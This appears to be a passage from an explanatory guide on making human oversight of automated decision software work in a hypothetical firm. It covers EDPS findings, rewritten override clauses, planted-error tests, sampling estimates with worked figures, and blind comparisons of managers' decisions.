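The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two are that a system will only encounter conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. Three are that the people supervising it know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. The other seven concern how people and systems work together, including the beliefs that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a person's presence means the decision isn't automated, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

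Another of the seven is the belief that operators have the authority to decide. The EDPS points out that people may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used a program to sort job seekers into three categories and gave its advisers formal authority to override it. But the advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The hypothetical firm's clause could fail in the same way if a regional director objects whenever a department head changes a shortlist.

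The EDPS recommends a wide range of measures, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Train people with examples of system failures | Tested: people relied on the system less afterwards |
| Ask reviewers for their own judgement first | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Explain the system's outputs | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Add a second reviewer | Tested with pairs who shared an aid, without effect; plausible for independent reviewers |
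| Mix test cases into the daily work | Used in airport security; plausible for managers |
| Allow enough time for each case | Plausible, since very short deadlines keep people close to the advice |
| Make sure nobody fears consequences for overriding | Plausible |
| Audit the reviewers and re-examine samples of decisions | Plausible as a safeguard, and necessary for measuring the result |

The Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention in 2025. It warned that time pressure and unclear interfaces can affect a reviewer's decision. In healthcare, Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. This advice agrees well with the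 reports on deployed systems, but neither document tests whether the measures help reviewers catch a larger share of errors.

### Rewriting the clause

The sentence "The department head has ultimate decision power" grants authority but doesn't ensure the other conditions an override right needs to work. The hypothetical firm could replace it with six provisions, each of which addresses a particular failure and has its own drawback.

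1. **"The department head may open every rejected application and add any applicant to the shortlist. For each vacancy, the head reads 40 rejected applications, chosen at random."** In the earlier example, the software left out 28 suitable people among the 380 it rejected, and the head had no way to recover them. A random 40 would contain about three of them on average, with only a 4% chance of containing none. This would not rescue most of the 28, but it would show the firm that its filter discards good applicants. At two minutes each, the reading takes 80 minutes.

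2. **"The head receives evidence that does not come from the software."** For a shortlist this means the applicants' CVs, for an appraisal the leave records, and for a price the warehouse count. Without such evidence, a manager can't tell a wrong output from a right one. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had it and often rejected wrong scores. Skitka's students also had it and often ignored it, so this provision is not enough by itself. The firm has to keep the evidence up to date, and more people will see personal data.

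3. **"The firm reserves at least five minutes for each shortlisted application and reduces the head's other work to match."** This is meant to prevent reviews like those at Cigna, where doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. Twenty applications take 100 minutes, so with the random sample the head needs three hours per vacancy. Reading all 400 applications for two minutes each would take more than 13 hours, so the software still saves time. A timer that blocks the "approve" button would be cheaper, but a head could answer emails until it runs out. Nobody knows whether five minutes is the right minimum, and easy cases will need less.

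4. **"Nobody may penalise a head for overriding the software in good faith, or set a target for agreeing with it. Heads explain a random sample of their decisions, whether they accepted or overrode the output."** When only overrides require a justification, a manager who is 85% sure of an error may still let it pass. Under this provision, accepting an output is no longer the easy way to avoid an explanation. The firm will probably get more overrides with weak reasons behind them. For routine prices it could limit their number, as the vending-machine retailer did.

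5. **"The head may suspend the software for a whole group of cases while the firm investigates."** If the appraisal software counts every parental leave as absence, overriding one score does nothing for the other employees affected. Suspension stops the error everywhere, but it also stops the correct outputs, and people have to do the work in the meantime. The firm therefore needs a fallback, such as last week's prices or last year's appraisal procedure, before anyone uses this power.

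6. **"A named executive owns the design of the software and of the review, and answers for errors that either one causes."** The department head did not choose the cut-off, the stand-in for merit or the Friday deadline, and should not take the blame for them. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations look for the causes of an error in the whole arrangement instead of blaming the last person involved. The owner needs time, a budget and access to the software's logs, which the firm may have to negotiate with its vendor.

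The owner can also watch for failures that individual managers are unlikely to notice. Suppose the pricing software is normally wrong 5% of the time. Each week an expert checks 20 randomly chosen prices, and the owner suspends the software if four or more are wrong. Software working normally would fail this check in about 1.6% of weeks, or slightly less than once a year. If its accuracy dropped to 60%, as in the second block of the heart-sound trial, each weekly check would have about a 98% chance of detecting the problem. These figures assume that the expert can recognise a wrong price and that errors occur independently. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can compare many cases.

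Each of the six provisions has a plausible reason behind it, but researchers have not tested them together. The firm could introduce them in some departments first and compare the results with those in other departments, much as Green proposes that agencies test oversight before they rely on it.

### Planting errors to estimate the catch rate

A company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many its managers correct. Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection. The software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted or missed them. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate errors into decision support systems and pointing them out when people miss them.

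Suppose the hypothetical firm plants 50 wrong prices over several months and the head of pricing catches 20 of them. The estimated catch rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. With ten planted errors and four catches, the range would be 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be very useful.

The firm also has to count false overrides, since a manager who overrode everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, since anyone can spot a heater priced at one cent. To avoid harming anyone outside the test, the firm should use invented applicants and stop wrong prices before they reach customers. Managers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, which benefits the firm but means the results apply only while the tests continue.

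### Re-examining a random sample

Planted errors show only how managers handle mistakes the firm has thought of. To find other mistakes, independent reviewers can re-examine real cases without seeing the software's output or the manager's decision. They should sample accepted and overridden outputs separately, because if managers override 4% of outputs, a single random sample of 300 would contain only about 12 overrides.

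Suppose the software produces 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations in a year, and managers accept 9,600 and override 400. The reviewers examine 200 accepted and 100 overridden recommendations. They find that 8 of the accepted ones and 40 of the overridden ones were wrong. Applying these shares to the whole year gives the following estimates:

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software was wrong** | 384 | 160 | 544 |
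| **Software was right** | 9,216 | 240 | 9,456 |
| **Total** | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The managers caught 160 of the software's 544 errors, a catch rate of about 29%, and wrongly overrode 240 of its 9,456 correct decisions, a false override rate of about 2.5%. With their overrides, the firm made 624 errors (the 384 they missed plus the 240 they added), whereas the software alone would have made 544.

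A firm can tell from the overridden cases alone whether managers removed more errors than they added. Estimating how many errors they missed requires the accepted cases, and that estimate is less certain. If a check of 200 accepted outputs finds 8 errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs could be roughly 2% to 8%. The catch rate could then be about 18% to 45%, even if the figure of 160 catches were exact. A firm that wants a narrower range has to examine more accepted cases.

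In hiring, the reviewers should also examine applications that the software filtered out and judge them against written criteria. The catch rate then measures how often managers agree with careful reviewers, who can also be wrong.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors only after a decision has taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends samples that cover different groups of people, and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. Because dismissals are rare and hard to undo, the hypothetical firm could have an independent person examine each one before it takes effect.

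### Comparing blind decisions

The firm can also hide the software's recommendation in a random tenth of cases and let managers decide without it. Where the right answers are known, the firm can then compare the accuracy of the software alone, managers alone, and managers who use the software.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People using the system should perform better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better program did no worse than recruiters working without a program, but they did not outperform the program alone. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, physicians performed better than the failing AI but worse than physicians judging without it.

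Even when nobody knows the right answer, blind decisions show how much the software influences managers. Suppose department heads agree with the software in 70% of blind cases and 95% of cases where they see its recommendation. Seeing the recommendation has changed the decision in at least a quarter of cases. Independent reviewers can look at a sample of both kinds and judge which decisions have better support in the evidence. If the blind decisions do, managers are following the software when their own judgement is better.

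Blind review, in which the manager judges a case without seeing the software's recommendation, takes longer and may give customers or applicants a worse decision if the software is better than the manager. The firm can avoid most of the harm to them by having the manager record a blind judgement, then showing the recommendation before the decision becomes final. It should still let managers see the recommendation from the start in some cases, since recording a judgement first may change how they respond to the recommendation.
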